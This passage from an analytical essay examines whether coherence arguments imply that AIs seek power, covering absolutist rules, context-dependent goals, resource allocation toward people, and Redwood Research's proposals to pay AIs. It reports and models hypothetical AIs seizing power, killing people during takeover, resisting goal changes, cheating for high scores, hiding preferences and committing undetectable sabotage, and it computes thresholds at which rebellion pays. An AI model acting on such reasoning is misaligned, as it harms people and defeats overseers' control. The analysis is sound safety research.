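Training might make an AI care about outcomes. One critic of Shah's argument pointed out that developers usually grade an AI on results. An AI that goes around in circles gets a lower grade even if it enjoys doing so, so training should remove a preference for such histories. Someone else replied that this is a good argument, but that it is about training rather than coherence. A case for expecting an AI to seek power needs both a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes and an account of what a capable agent that cares about outcomes would do. Coherence helps only with the account. The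 person who replied expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, for several reasons, but thinks nobody has proved that they must.

### Caring about what happens along the way

Coherence rules out more when the utility function covers only final outcomes than when it covers complete histories. An eater who cares only about the slice and the money they end up with makes a mistake by paying three cents to get the same slice back. With a utility function over complete histories, no choice has to be a mistake. Many of the preferences we might want an AI to have fall between these two cases.

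In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, called a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the action. Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it accomplished. But he thinks it could also have other preferences. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend can apply all their intelligence to being one, without treating friendship as a means to some later result.

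In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over at the end. This plan wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants the person to keep power continuously. He offers this only as a toy example, but it shows how much the exact form of a preference matters.

Suppose an AI is choosing among three plans for the next hundred years. If it leaves people in charge, they have a 90% chance of staying in charge throughout and a 10% chance of losing power immediately and permanently. If it seizes power for 99 years, people have a 99% chance of getting power back for the last year. If it seizes power for one year and uses the time to remove threats, people have a 99% chance of being in charge for the other 99 years.

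| What the AI values | Leave people in charge | Seize power for 99 years | Seize power for 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in charge in the last year (1 or 0) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Number of years with people in charge | 90 | 0.99 | 98.01 |
| People in charge in every year (1 or 0) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the expected utilities for a perfectly coherent AI. The AI that cares only about the last year would seize power and is indifferent between the short and long seizures. The AI that counts every year would reject the long seizure but still choose the short one. Only the AI that wants people in charge without interruption would not seize power. However, if people lost power for any reason, this AI would no longer care whether they got it back. We could fix that by adding a small term to its utility function for the number of years people are in charge.

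Another difficulty is that preferences about one's own actions may not rule out getting someone else to act. A commenter on Byrnes's essay compared them to disgust at picking up insects, which may leave a person quite happy to have someone else do it. Similarly, an AI that objects only to killing people itself might not object to arranging for someone else to kill them. Byrnes complains that people picture such an AI as grudgingly following a rule while looking for loopholes. The commenter replied that even an AI that sincerely wants to follow a rule will look for plans that achieve its other goals without breaking it, and some of those plans will look like loopholes to us. An AI that wants people to stay in charge, whoever threatens their control, avoids this particular problem with delegation. Whether an AI would keep preferences about its own actions when it revised itself is a separate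 question from whether they are coherent.

Byrnes had also written that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect a superintelligence to be purely consequentialist by default. He thought their argument that it would behave like a utility maximizer was circular because it assumed consequentialist preferences. The same commenter objected that Yudkowsky had not assumed them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky usually makes clear what an imaginary agent wants before he tests its choices. For example, he stipulates that Robert, a hospital administrator, cares only about the number of lives saved. He also considers a person who values the comfortable feeling of certainty while making a decision. He grants that this preference is not mathematically improper, but doubts that the feeling should matter more than millions of dollars or human lives.

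Byrnes remained unconvinced, but he added that he might be misreading Yudkowsky, and changed his question to why *someone* might expect pure consequentialism. The remark about certainty supports the commenter, since a feeling during a decision is not a final outcome. But anyone arguing for AI risk still has to specify what the AI's preferences are about, and readers can easily miss this step when an example already specifies them.

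### Rules that an AI would never break

A coherent AI can have a strong aversion to killing, but if the aversion has a finite weight, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Some people would prefer an AI that refuses to kill whatever the benefit. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes how such an AI could make decisions, and argues that neither reason nor training would push it to become an expected utility maximizer.

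Barrington's AI first compares its options by how seriously they can be expected to violate its duties, and considers everything else only to break ties. Taken literally, this rule would paralyze it, since even driving to the supermarket carries a tiny risk of killing someone. So the AI rounds the expected violation before it compares. Suppose killing one person counts as 1, and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% risk of killing one person comes to 0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk for a good enough reason. A 1% risk of killing a thousand people comes to 10, and the AI will refuse it if it has an option that violates no duty.

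An AI could abuse the rounding by dividing one certain killing into a hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk. To prevent this, Barrington suggests that the AI round more finely as the risks it has taken add up.

Such an AI violates independence, as one of Barrington's examples shows. Ronnie is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, knowing that exactly one chamber is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, while not pulling it will let many other people die. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody will die either way.

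If Ronnie knew that the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty not to kill Amber would stop him from pulling the trigger. If he knew that it was elsewhere, he wouldn't pull it either, since that would frighten Amber for nothing. But he doesn't know, and he treats the 1% risk of killing her as zero. If enough other lives are at stake, a 1% chance of losing them is worse than probably frightening her. So he pulls the trigger, although he wouldn't if he knew where the bullet was.

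A trader could exploit this, much as the trader with the lottery ticket did. Suppose the trader knows where the bullet is and will tell Ronnie unless he pays $10. If Ronnie finds out, he won't pull the trigger, and the many other people will be in danger. So he pays to stay ignorant and pulls the trigger. He could have had the same result for free by listening and pulling the trigger anyway.

Barrington answers such arguments by pointing out that they judge an agent only by outcomes, which an absolutist does not. Listening and then pulling the trigger regardless could mean knowingly killing Amber, so Ronnie wouldn't consider it the better plan. This seems a fair reply, and it relies on the same freedom as the twitching robot. If killing Amber knowingly and killing her by accident are different outcomes, we can even find utilities that fit Ronnie's choices. Let a fright be worth −0.1, an accidental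 killing −1, the many other deaths −1,000, and a knowing killing −10,000. If Ronnie doesn't know where the bullet is, pulling the trigger is worth

0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.109,

and not pulling it is worth 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. These numbers stop working if so many lives are at stake that losing them is worse than −10,000. A true absolutist would still refuse to kill knowingly, and no finite number can represent that.

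Barrington also argues that training needn't wear the duty away. Developers could penalize an AI for taking an unacceptable risk even when things turn out well. An AI doctor would then lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if it cured the patient's headache. Or the developers could train one part of the system to propose actions and another to veto the ones that are too risky. The AI wouldn't get more reward by dropping its duty in either case. Barrington acknowledges that this protection depends on how well the developers describe the duty. For example, an AI with a duty not to kill people might still make their lives unbearable.

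### Goals that depend on the context

An agent that cares only about final outcomes could still change its mind about which outcomes it wants. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why so many writers assume that an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would not. These writers seem to imagine a set of abilities, such as playing chess or inferring what people are thinking, inside a wrapper. The wrapper contains the final goal and controls when the AI uses each ability, and nothing the AI learns can change the goal.

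But the wrapper isn't what makes the AI capable, because "maximize paperclips" contains nothing about how to win at chess. Humans have very general abilities without a wrapper, and their goals often change in ways they welcome. In a note, nostalgebraist adds that the question is whether an AI's preferences are fixed, not whether they are consistent. This could matter a great deal to people, since an AI without a wrapper might have moral doubts and listen to arguments, as nostalgebraist does. One reply to the post agrees that an AI's goals would probably vary with the situation and develop over time, but doubts that people could persuade an AI much more intelligent than they are.

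Another blogger, titotal, argues that training would eliminate "fanatical" AIs, which have a fixed goal they will do anything to achieve. In his example, a company has two AIs that make red paint and decides to switch to blue. The fanatical AI would lose everything it values if it accepted the change, so it has to rebel, and the company will probably catch it and delete it. The easygoing AI accepts the upgrade, gets more computing power and starts making blue paint. Killing hundreds or thousands of people would also get an AI shut down, though a few secret killings or the defeat of all humanity might benefit it. The argument assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard.

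This is a good reason to expect developers to remove AIs that rebel too early, but a weaker reason to expect them to remove fixed goals. A fanatical AI that nobody has tried to change, or one that is waiting until it can win, could look just like the easygoing one. The easygoing AI could also have a fixed goal, such as doing well at whatever job it currently has.

The critic who calls an AI "monomaniacal" if its values never vary with context made his case in a 2026 essay. He replaces the usual utility function *U*(*s*), where *s* is a state of the world, with *U*(*s*, *c*), where *c* is the context in which the AI makes its judgment. Suppose there are three states and four contexts, and each utility is either 0 or 1. Then there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible functions *U*(*s*, *c*), and only 2³ = 8 of them ignore the context. With realistic numbers of states and contexts, that share is practically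 zero. The critic infers that an AI almost certainly starts out with goals that vary with context.

He doesn't expect training to change this. Suppose the best route from A to D goes through B and then C. One AI might want D from the start and plan the route. Another might want B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both do perfectly in training, but they could behave very differently in an unfamiliar place.

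The example with the two AIs is convincing, but the counting argument isn't, because it treats all functions as equally likely. Nearly all the ways of assigning labels to photographs are nonsense too, yet training reliably finds some that label cats correctly. The critic concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would stick with a plan to seize power, because it might abandon the plan halfway or undo what it had done, and have almost no effect on the universe.

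Whether coherence puts pressure on such an AI depends on whether its goals in one context extend to what happens in other contexts. Suppose an AI manages a plot of land, and wants paperclips on weekdays and trees on weekends. It might value paperclips made on weekdays and trees planted on weekends. The context is then part of the outcome, and a single, unchanging utility function covers the whole week by adding the number of paperclips made from Monday to Friday to the number of trees planted on Saturday and Sunday. Because the function doesn't change, the AI approves on Friday of planting trees on Saturday.

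For the same reason, Grace sees no obvious pressure on someone who values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. But other people could create that pressure. If you won't pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to change the AI.

Alternatively, on weekdays the AI might want as many paperclips as possible for the rest of time, and on weekends it might want as many trees as possible for the rest of time. Every Monday it spends $1,000 to clear the trees and build a factory. Every Saturday it spends another $1,000 to demolish the factory and plant trees. After a year it has spent $104,000, and the land is as it was at the start. The AI satisfies the axioms on each day taken separately, but it is wasting money it could use for either goal.

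The AI could do better by permanently giving five-sevenths of the land to the factory and two-sevenths to trees. If the benefit of each use depends only on how much land it gets and for how long, the AI would get as much from both as before and save the $104,000. A capable AI therefore has a reason to settle the conflict, and it can do so without giving up either goal. But it might instead foresee on a Monday what it will do on Saturday, and alter itself so that it never wants trees again. Both solutions end the waste, and coherence doesn't favor either.

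According to nostalgebraist, the usual argument that an AI would protect its goals from change applies only if the AI already has a wrapper. The example suggests that the AI needs only a current goal about the distant future. Such a goal gives it a reason on Monday to protect that goal, even though its goal has changed every week until now.

It is risky to count on a dangerous AI losing interest in its goal. An AI that only wants things within its present context has little reason to seize power or to prevent its goals from changing. But an AI whose present goal is far-reaching has a reason to act before that goal changes, and it may do something nobody can reverse, such as killing everyone.

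*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues, with low confidence, that unchanging final goals are unnatural for intelligent systems, and points out that neither humans nor other animals have them. One commenter expects AIs to have many values that influence them in different situations, and to become more coherent by keeping these values from interfering with each other. On this view, they wouldn't want to become maximizers of one fixed utility function, because that would conflict with the values they already had. Another commenter replied that they might still build a separate AI that maximizes one, since humans are building new kinds of AI even though they don't have fixed goals either.

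## When does an agent with many goals act as if it had one?

An AI can care about people, satisfy all four axioms and still use all its resources to make paperclips. Another AI that cares far less about people might look after them for as long as it exists. The two AIs could even have the same two terms in their utility functions, but they differ in how much each additional unit of resources is worth to them.

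Let the AI's total resources be 1, and let *h* be the share it spends on people, which leaves 1 − *h* for paperclips. In *U* = *P* + *wH*, the weight on people, *w*, compared a person with a paperclip, but here it compares resources spent on people with resources spent on paperclips. An AI might value one good life as highly as a thousand paperclips and still have a tiny *w* in this sense, because the energy that keeps a person alive for a lifetime could make far more than a thousand paperclips.

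### When every unit is worth the same

In the simplest case, the last unit of resources does the AI as much good as the first. Economists call this constant returns. The utility function is

*U* = (1 − *h*) + *wh*.

When the AI moves a unit from paperclips to people, it loses 1 and gains *w*. If *w* is below 1, each move is a net loss, so people get nothing, whether *w* is 0 or 0.999. If *w* is even slightly above 1, say 1.001, people get everything and the AI stops making paperclips.

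The losing concern can still break ties. If two factories make equally many paperclips and one poisons fewer people, the AI will choose that one. But nobody could detect the concern by looking at the AI's budget.

An agent that cares slightly about something may spend none of its resources on it. In an online discussion of AI takeover, a commenter called it a fallacy to expect the agent to spend a slight share, and gave an example with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and doesn't care about variety, will just eat peaches rather than buy apples 1% of the time.

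### When each unit is worth less than the last

Most people do get tired of peaches. The tenth is worth less to them than the first, which is an example of diminishing returns. A standard way to represent this is with logarithms, which rise by the same amount each time a quantity doubles:

*U* = (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *h*) + *w* ln *h*.

Spending slightly more on people raises the second part at a rate of *w*/*h* and lowers the first at a rate of (1 − *w*)/(1 − *h*). The AI does best where these rates are equal, which is at *h* = *w*. People therefore get a share of the resources exactly equal to their weight, whether that is a quarter or a billionth. The split stays the same if the AI becomes ten times richer, because the extra wealth adds the same amount to *U* however the AI divides its resources.

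If this AI cares slightly about people, it does give them a small share. But using ln *h* is a strong assumption. It falls without limit as *h* approaches zero, so the AI would refuse any gamble with even the smallest chance of leaving people with nothing, which violates continuity. We can fix this by replacing ln *h* with ln(*h* + *k*), where *k* is a small positive number. The AI then gives people a share of *w* − *k*(1 − *w*), or nothing if that is negative. If *w* is one billionth, people get nine-tenths of a billionth when *k* is one ten-billionth, and nothing when *k* is one millionth.

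Diminishing returns don't guarantee people a share of the AI's resources. If returns never increase, people get something only if the first unit spent on them is worth more to the AI than the last unit it would otherwise spend on paperclips.

### When people need only so much

A concern for people might also be satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it completely. Let *c* be the share of resources that keeps people alive and well. The AI gains *w* if it spends at least *c* on them, and spending more adds nothing. Sparing people is worth 1 − *c* + *w* to the AI, and not sparing them is worth 1. It therefore spares them if *w* is greater than *c*, and never gives them more than *c*.

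For an AI that uses all the Sun's energy, one estimate of *c* is the share of sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, with a hole in it so that Earth still gets light. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometers and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometers from the Sun. The hole therefore takes up

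π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the shell, or slightly less than half a billionth.

An AI that gives sparing people a weight of 10⁻⁹ would leave the hole, because sparing them is worth about twice as much to it as the light it gives up. An AI with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ would close the hole, because the light is worth four and a half times as much to it as the people are. Both AIs would use the other 99.9999999% of the sunlight in the same way.

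The energy an AI would have to give up for people also depends on what it wants for them. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Even if housing and farming under artificial light took a thousand times more, the AI with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ would provide it, as long as life indoors satisfied its concern for people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the possibility that a slightly caring AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

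If the AI commands *N* stars like the Sun, sparing Earth's sunlight takes a smaller share of its resources:

*c* = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / *N*.

With five stars, *c* is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, and the AI with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ would leave the hole after all. With a hundred billion stars, roughly the number in our galaxy, *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻²¹.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that *w* stays the same while the AI's resources grow. Suppose the AI has constant returns to paperclips and values humanity's survival at a fixed number of them. A second star doubles the paperclips it can make, so *w* halves along with *c*. The AI still gives up as many paperclips as before by leaving Earth its sunlight. The extra stars help people only if they make further paperclips less valuable to the AI, or if its concern for people grows with its wealth.

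The commenter with the peaches made a similar point. Even if sparing Earth meant giving up only one of a billion galaxies, the AI would still be giving up an entire galaxy. Someone replied that some people would give a certain fraction of their wealth to a cause even if they learned that they were extremely rich, and that an AI might care about humans in this way. They added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another participant thought an advanced mind was unlikely to be so insensitive to scale, because the same habit would weaken many of its other abilities. A coherent agent could judge the sacrifice either as a fraction of its wealth or as an absolute amount.

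### Terms that level off at different rates

The commenter who defended Amodei claimed that when an AI's terms level off at different rates, nearly everything goes to the slowest. We can test this with two terms. Suppose the AI has 1,000,000 units of resources, spends *x* on people and *y* on paperclips, and has the utility function

*U* = *w*(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) + 1 − 1/(1 + *y*).

The first term approaches a limit of *w* and the second a limit of 1, but the first gets close much faster. Seven units bring the concern for people to 99.9% of its limit, while the paperclip term takes 999 units to reach the same percentage.

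The AI does best when a little more of either is worth the same to it:

*w* *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> = 1/(1 + *y*)², or *x* = 2 ln(1 + *y*) + ln *w*.

If this gives a negative *x*, people get nothing.

| Total units | Weight on people | Units for people | Share for paperclips | How far the concern for people is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 28 | 99.997% | Almost completely |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 7 | 99.999% | 99.9% |
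| 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 | 99.998% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The commenter was right about the shares, since paperclips get more than 99.99% in every row. But with a million units, the AI satisfies its concern for people almost fully, even when that concern has a weight of only one billionth. When the weight is made a billion times smaller, people get 7 units instead of 28.

People do so well because each extra unit the AI spends on paperclips adds less utility than the one before. After it has spent nearly a million units on them, one more adds about a trillionth. Spending on people at first adds about a billionth per unit, a thousand times more. If the AI has only 1,000 units, another unit spent on paperclips still adds about a millionth, so people get nothing. It needs about 31,600 units before it spends anything on people.

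An AI like this could neglect people while it had few resources and be generous once it had many, without ever changing its preferences. Anyone who died in the meantime would not benefit from that generosity. An AI that cared about the whole future and expected to have many resources later would have a reason to keep people alive until then, if it had enough resources to do so.

Adding more terms makes the contrast sharper. Suppose there are 99 fast terms, each with a weight of 1, and one slow term. Each fast term gets about 28 units, so together they use less than 0.3% of the million. From the outside, the AI would seem to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, even though it had almost completely satisfied the other 99.

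Human welfare could also be the term that levels off slowly. If it has a weight of one billionth, and paperclips level off quickly with a weight of 1, the agent puts 48 units into paperclips and the other 999,952 into human welfare. A tiny weight is enough for a term to get nearly all the units if extra units would add little to any other term.

People do badly if some other term never levels off. If we replace the paperclip term with *y*, each unit of paperclips adds 1 to the AI's utility, however many it already has. A concern with a weight below 1 then gets no resources, even if the AI owns every star it can reach.

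In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like the table's second row, an AI that gives human values a low weight that matters once its other values are saturated. They don't dispute that people could do well under such an AI. Their objection is that they expect an AI to end up with at most a few humanlike values, which is different from having all of our values at a low weight.

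### Would a superintelligence spare a little sunlight?

Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun responds to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to $77.18 of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it.

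Some readers thought this was a poor example, since Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Another pointed out that he would go broke if he gave $77 to everyone, whereas the superintelligence would have to spare only one Earth. But it could do many other things with the same amount of sunlight, and something has to make it choose Earth. Yudkowsky notes that even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them. Similarly, if the logarithmic AI had more than 2.2 billion equally weighted terms, each would get less than Earth's share of the sunlight.

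Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but thinks that whether he would depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. In our terms, he is describing an AI with a *w* of zero. No value of *c* is low enough for that AI, because *c* is always greater than zero. This seems correct as a reply to people who rely only on the size of the solar system.

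People couldn't count on buying sunlight from such an AI either. Economists have shown that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both will go on existing. A superintelligence could take the sunlight, and would have no reason to leave people any unless they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could itself. Yudkowsky compares this to the situation of horses, which weren't always worth the cost of their hay once there were cars.

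The argument doesn't apply to an AI whose *w* is greater than *c*. Yudkowsky makes this exception himself when he writes that the AI has no reason to leave the hole open unless it is fond of something on Earth that needs light. He also thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that fondness, but that is a separate argument.

He also explains why a superintelligence wouldn't be content with a few gigawatts. If training produces a messy utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one of them probably covers so much of the world that the AI can always do slightly better by using more energy. He thinks this is enough to make the AI want to enclose the whole Sun. That seems plausible, and the slow term in our example works the same way, since another unit of paperclips always adds something. But the AI in our example still leaves 7 units for people. To predict that an AI would take Earth's light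 too, we have to know that the light would add more utility through the piece that always benefits from more energy than through the piece that concerns people.

The main thing an AI would lose by sparing people may be time rather than sunlight. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that the byproducts of rapid industrial growth were a more plausible threat to people than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research makes a similar guess and estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

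An impatient AI would lose much more from the delay. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it hopes to gain by about 0.8%. To outweigh that loss, its concern for people would need a weight of about 0.008, roughly eight million times greater than a billionth. The AI might also be in a race with other AIs, or never get around to something that matters so little to it, as often happens in human organizations. Redwood Research guesses there is a 20% chance that reasons like these would keep an AI from acting on a small concern for people.

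### Something similar that scores better

Soares also objects that the AI might enjoy puppets more than the people it could make them from, and this is harder to answer. Suppose the AI's second term counts cheerful, humanlike faces, and a unit of resources produces a thousand times as many of these faces when spent on puppets as when spent on people. The AI will then spend all the resources it sets aside for this term on puppets.

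Diminishing returns don't protect people here. They limit how much the AI spends on the term as a whole, but people and puppets both contribute to that term, and puppets contribute more per unit of resources. Returns within the term are constant, so the better option gets everything, even if its advantage is only 0.1%. A satiable concern has the same problem. If people require 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the resources and equally satisfying puppets require 10⁻¹², an AI with a weight of 10⁻⁹ on the concern could provide either, and would choose the puppets.

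The outcome is different if the AI cares about the people who already exist and what they want. No puppet can take their place, because making one does nothing for a person who doesn't want to die. If this concern has its own weight, the AI spares people whenever that weight is greater than *c*, however good its puppets are.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in an essay about being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). He argues that being nice means giving some weight to the preferences of the agents you deal with, which differs from having a favorite use for matter. Like Clippy, a powerful utilitarian who wanted only the greatest total pleasure would have a reason to replace us, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

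Carlsmith imagines a group of people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. They obey the law, store them in their own garages and backyards, and never harm anyone. Even if they came to own most of the universe, everyone else could live safely on what remained. He would still consider it a catastrophic waste to turn nearly all reachable resources into paperclips, but he distinguishes this from killing people and taking what they have.

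Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether even humans have such a concern in a pure form. The arithmetic can't settle that, but it shows that two AIs that put equal weight on "people" could treat us very differently, depending on whether anything other than us can satisfy that term.

### The cost of leaving rivals alive

In the same 2023 post, Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people. A civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them closely enough to stop them from ever building a rival in secret.

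We can add this to *c*, what the AI gives up by sparing people. Besides the sunlight, *c* then includes the resources used to guard people and the chance that they make the AI lose everything despite the guarding. For an AI with a weight of 10⁻⁹, the sunlight uses up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which leaves 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the rest. Even if guarding people took no resources, the AI would accept at most about one chance in 1.8 billion of losing everything.

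Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could do better than this, though it sounds demanding. He estimated that it could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. Soares may still be right that killing people is easier, and an AI that doesn't care about them at all would then kill them. But an AI that cares slightly will accept some extra trouble to avoid it.

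These estimates are for an AI that has already taken over. An AI that is still trying to take over gives up much more by sparing people. Suppose it has a 99% chance of success if it kills everyone and a 98% chance if it doesn't. Ignoring the sunlight, sparing people is worth 0.98 × (1 + *w*) to it and killing them is worth 0.99, so it spares them only if the weight *w* is greater than about 0.01, which is far more than one billionth.

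Redwood Research therefore separates deaths during a takeover from deaths caused by later industrial growth, and doesn't expect a very small concern for people to prevent many of the takeover deaths. It also notes that killing people might not help the AI take over, for instance if it needed human allies for a while. In what it calls "pretty low-effort notes", it guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act against their developers' intentions, would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction.

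### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

As long as people are in control, they face the opposite choice, which is whether to spend a little on what an AI wants. An AI with constant returns to resources would be very expensive to satisfy. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would turn down anything less than half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns instead, ideally with a utility function such as

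*u* = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*m*</sup>,

where *m* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This has the same shape as the fast term in our example. Owning the universe is worth at most 1 to this AI, so a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. But it would still rebel if it were certain to succeed, because its utility never quite stops rising.

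Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from preferences that an AI might pick up by accident in training, such as wanting high scores for their own sake. A developer needs almost no resources to give the AI high scores, but an AI that can get them only by cheating has a reason to cheat. Redwood Research compares such a preference to hunger, which good people feel too, although most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

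The proposal includes a way to find out how much is enough. The developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. The developer then adjusts the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, the same method we used to find the utility of pineapple pizza. If the best cheap outcome has a utility of 1 and the neutral one has a utility of 0, the payment has a utility of about 0.99.

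The developer then makes this payment for every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless it catches the AI undermining the developer's control. An AI with no other unintended preferences would rebel only if its chance of success were greater than 0.99 times the probability it assigned to being paid. If it were 90% sure of payment, it would need a chance of success above 89%.

Redwood Research hopes that such an AI would also do better work on tasks that are hard to check, such as AI safety research. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found food elsewhere. An AI that already has its score could concentrate on the task if it also wants to help.

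Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. An AI might hide a preference because it expects disapproval, or doubt that the developer will honor the offer. Redwood Research tried a version of the offer on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences.

Payment could also make an AI lazier if its desire for a high score had kept it working after a program failed its tests ten times. More training might fix this, but it might also teach the AI to want more than the developer can easily give.

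A more serious problem arises if the AI also has an ambitious goal, such as gaining long-term power. Suppose high scores make up 90% of what it wants and power the other 10%, and a successful takeover would give it both. Without the payments, it gets half the score it wants, which is worth 0.45, so it would rebel if its chance of success were above 45%. With them, it gets 99% of that score, which is worth about 0.89, so it would rebel only if its chance were above 89%. The payments make open rebellion much less attractive, but they don't deter sabotage that nobody could detect. Since the AI no longer has to worry about its score, its desire for power could determine whether it commits such sabotage. Redwood Research thinks this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to make the payments.

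It also doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity might be 99.9% sure that it could take over, so a payment worth 0.99 would not stop it.

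## Could something other than coherence remove a small concern for people?

The threat of exploitation gives an AI no reason to drop a concern for people that isn't part of a preference cycle, but the concern could disappear in other ways. The AI might come to prefer simpler goals, change its mind about what kindness means, or fall behind AIs that care only about growth. Some people describe these changes as the AI becoming more coherent, but the arguments for expecting them rely on further premises that the coherence theorems don't settle.

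### Why an AI would usually keep the concern

Omohundro expected almost any advanced AI to have a drive to protect its goals, because an agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines someone trying to modify a chess robot so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist because it would end up playing less chess. By the same reasoning, a robot that already valued both games would resist a change that made it stop valuing checkers.

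For example, the AI with the utility function *U* = *P* + *wH* and a weight of 0.001 on human welfare prefers the shared world, with 4 million paperclips and 8 billion people living well, to the factory world, with 10 million paperclips and no people. If it deleted its concern for people, it would build the factory world. That would add 6 million paperclips but lose human welfare that it now values at 8 million paperclips, so the deletion would lower utility by 2 million, as measured by its present utility function.

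More generally, suppose the AI will bring about *P*₁ and *H*₁ if it keeps both terms, and *P*₂ and *H*₂ if it keeps only paperclips. Deleting the second term changes its utility, as it measures utility now, by

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) − *w*(*H*₁ − *H*₂).

This can't be positive. If it were, the AI would already prefer the second outcome and could choose it without deleting anything. The only possible gain is what the AI saves by having a simpler goal, such as memory or computing time.

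| Weight on human welfare | What the AI builds if it keeps the concern | Paperclips' worth of utility lost by deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Shared world | 74 million |
| 0.001 | Shared world | 2 million |
| 0.00076 | Shared world | 80,000 |
| 0.0007 | Factory world | 0 |

Goal preservation therefore protects a small concern as long as it affects what the AI does. In the last row, the concern has no effect on what the AI does, so the AI could delete it to save a little memory.

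Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists deletion of this kind as one of three exceptions to goal preservation. An AI might delete part of its utility function if that part took up significant storage space and the AI didn't expect to use it, though he thought this was unlikely to happen. The other two exceptions are utility functions that refer to themselves, and threats, where an agent adopts a taste for revenge to deter its enemies.

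An AI should also be slow to conclude that it will never use a term. In the earlier example with two terms that level off, an AI with a weight of one billionth on people used no resources for them until it had about 31,600 units. If it expected to exceed that amount later, deleting the term beforehand would be a mistake by its own standards.

Storage may not use the most resources. In a discussion of whether AIs would be slightly nice, one commenter argued that working out how much sunlight to spare for people would take an AI more resources than the sunlight was worth. People would also complicate all its other plans, by ruling out mathematical shortcuts that would work in an empty solar system. Both would use real resources, so we should add them to *c*, the share of resources that the AI gives up by sparing people. But a billionth of the Sun's output is about half a million times the power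 that 8 billion human bodies run on, which could power a lot of thinking. The AI could also make the decision once and then plan around the Earth.

Goal preservation has other limits. An AI can preserve its goals only if it can foresee what a change would do and prevent it, but developers retrain models without asking them. Omohundro also expects an agent to accept new goals if the alternative is worse. For example, a system that had become poor might take payment to promote a company's products, and one that had lost a war would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. An AI under this kind of pressure might give up its concern for people first, because it would miss that least. But people who defeated an AI might be able to make it adopt a concern for people.

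### Rules about the AI's own conduct

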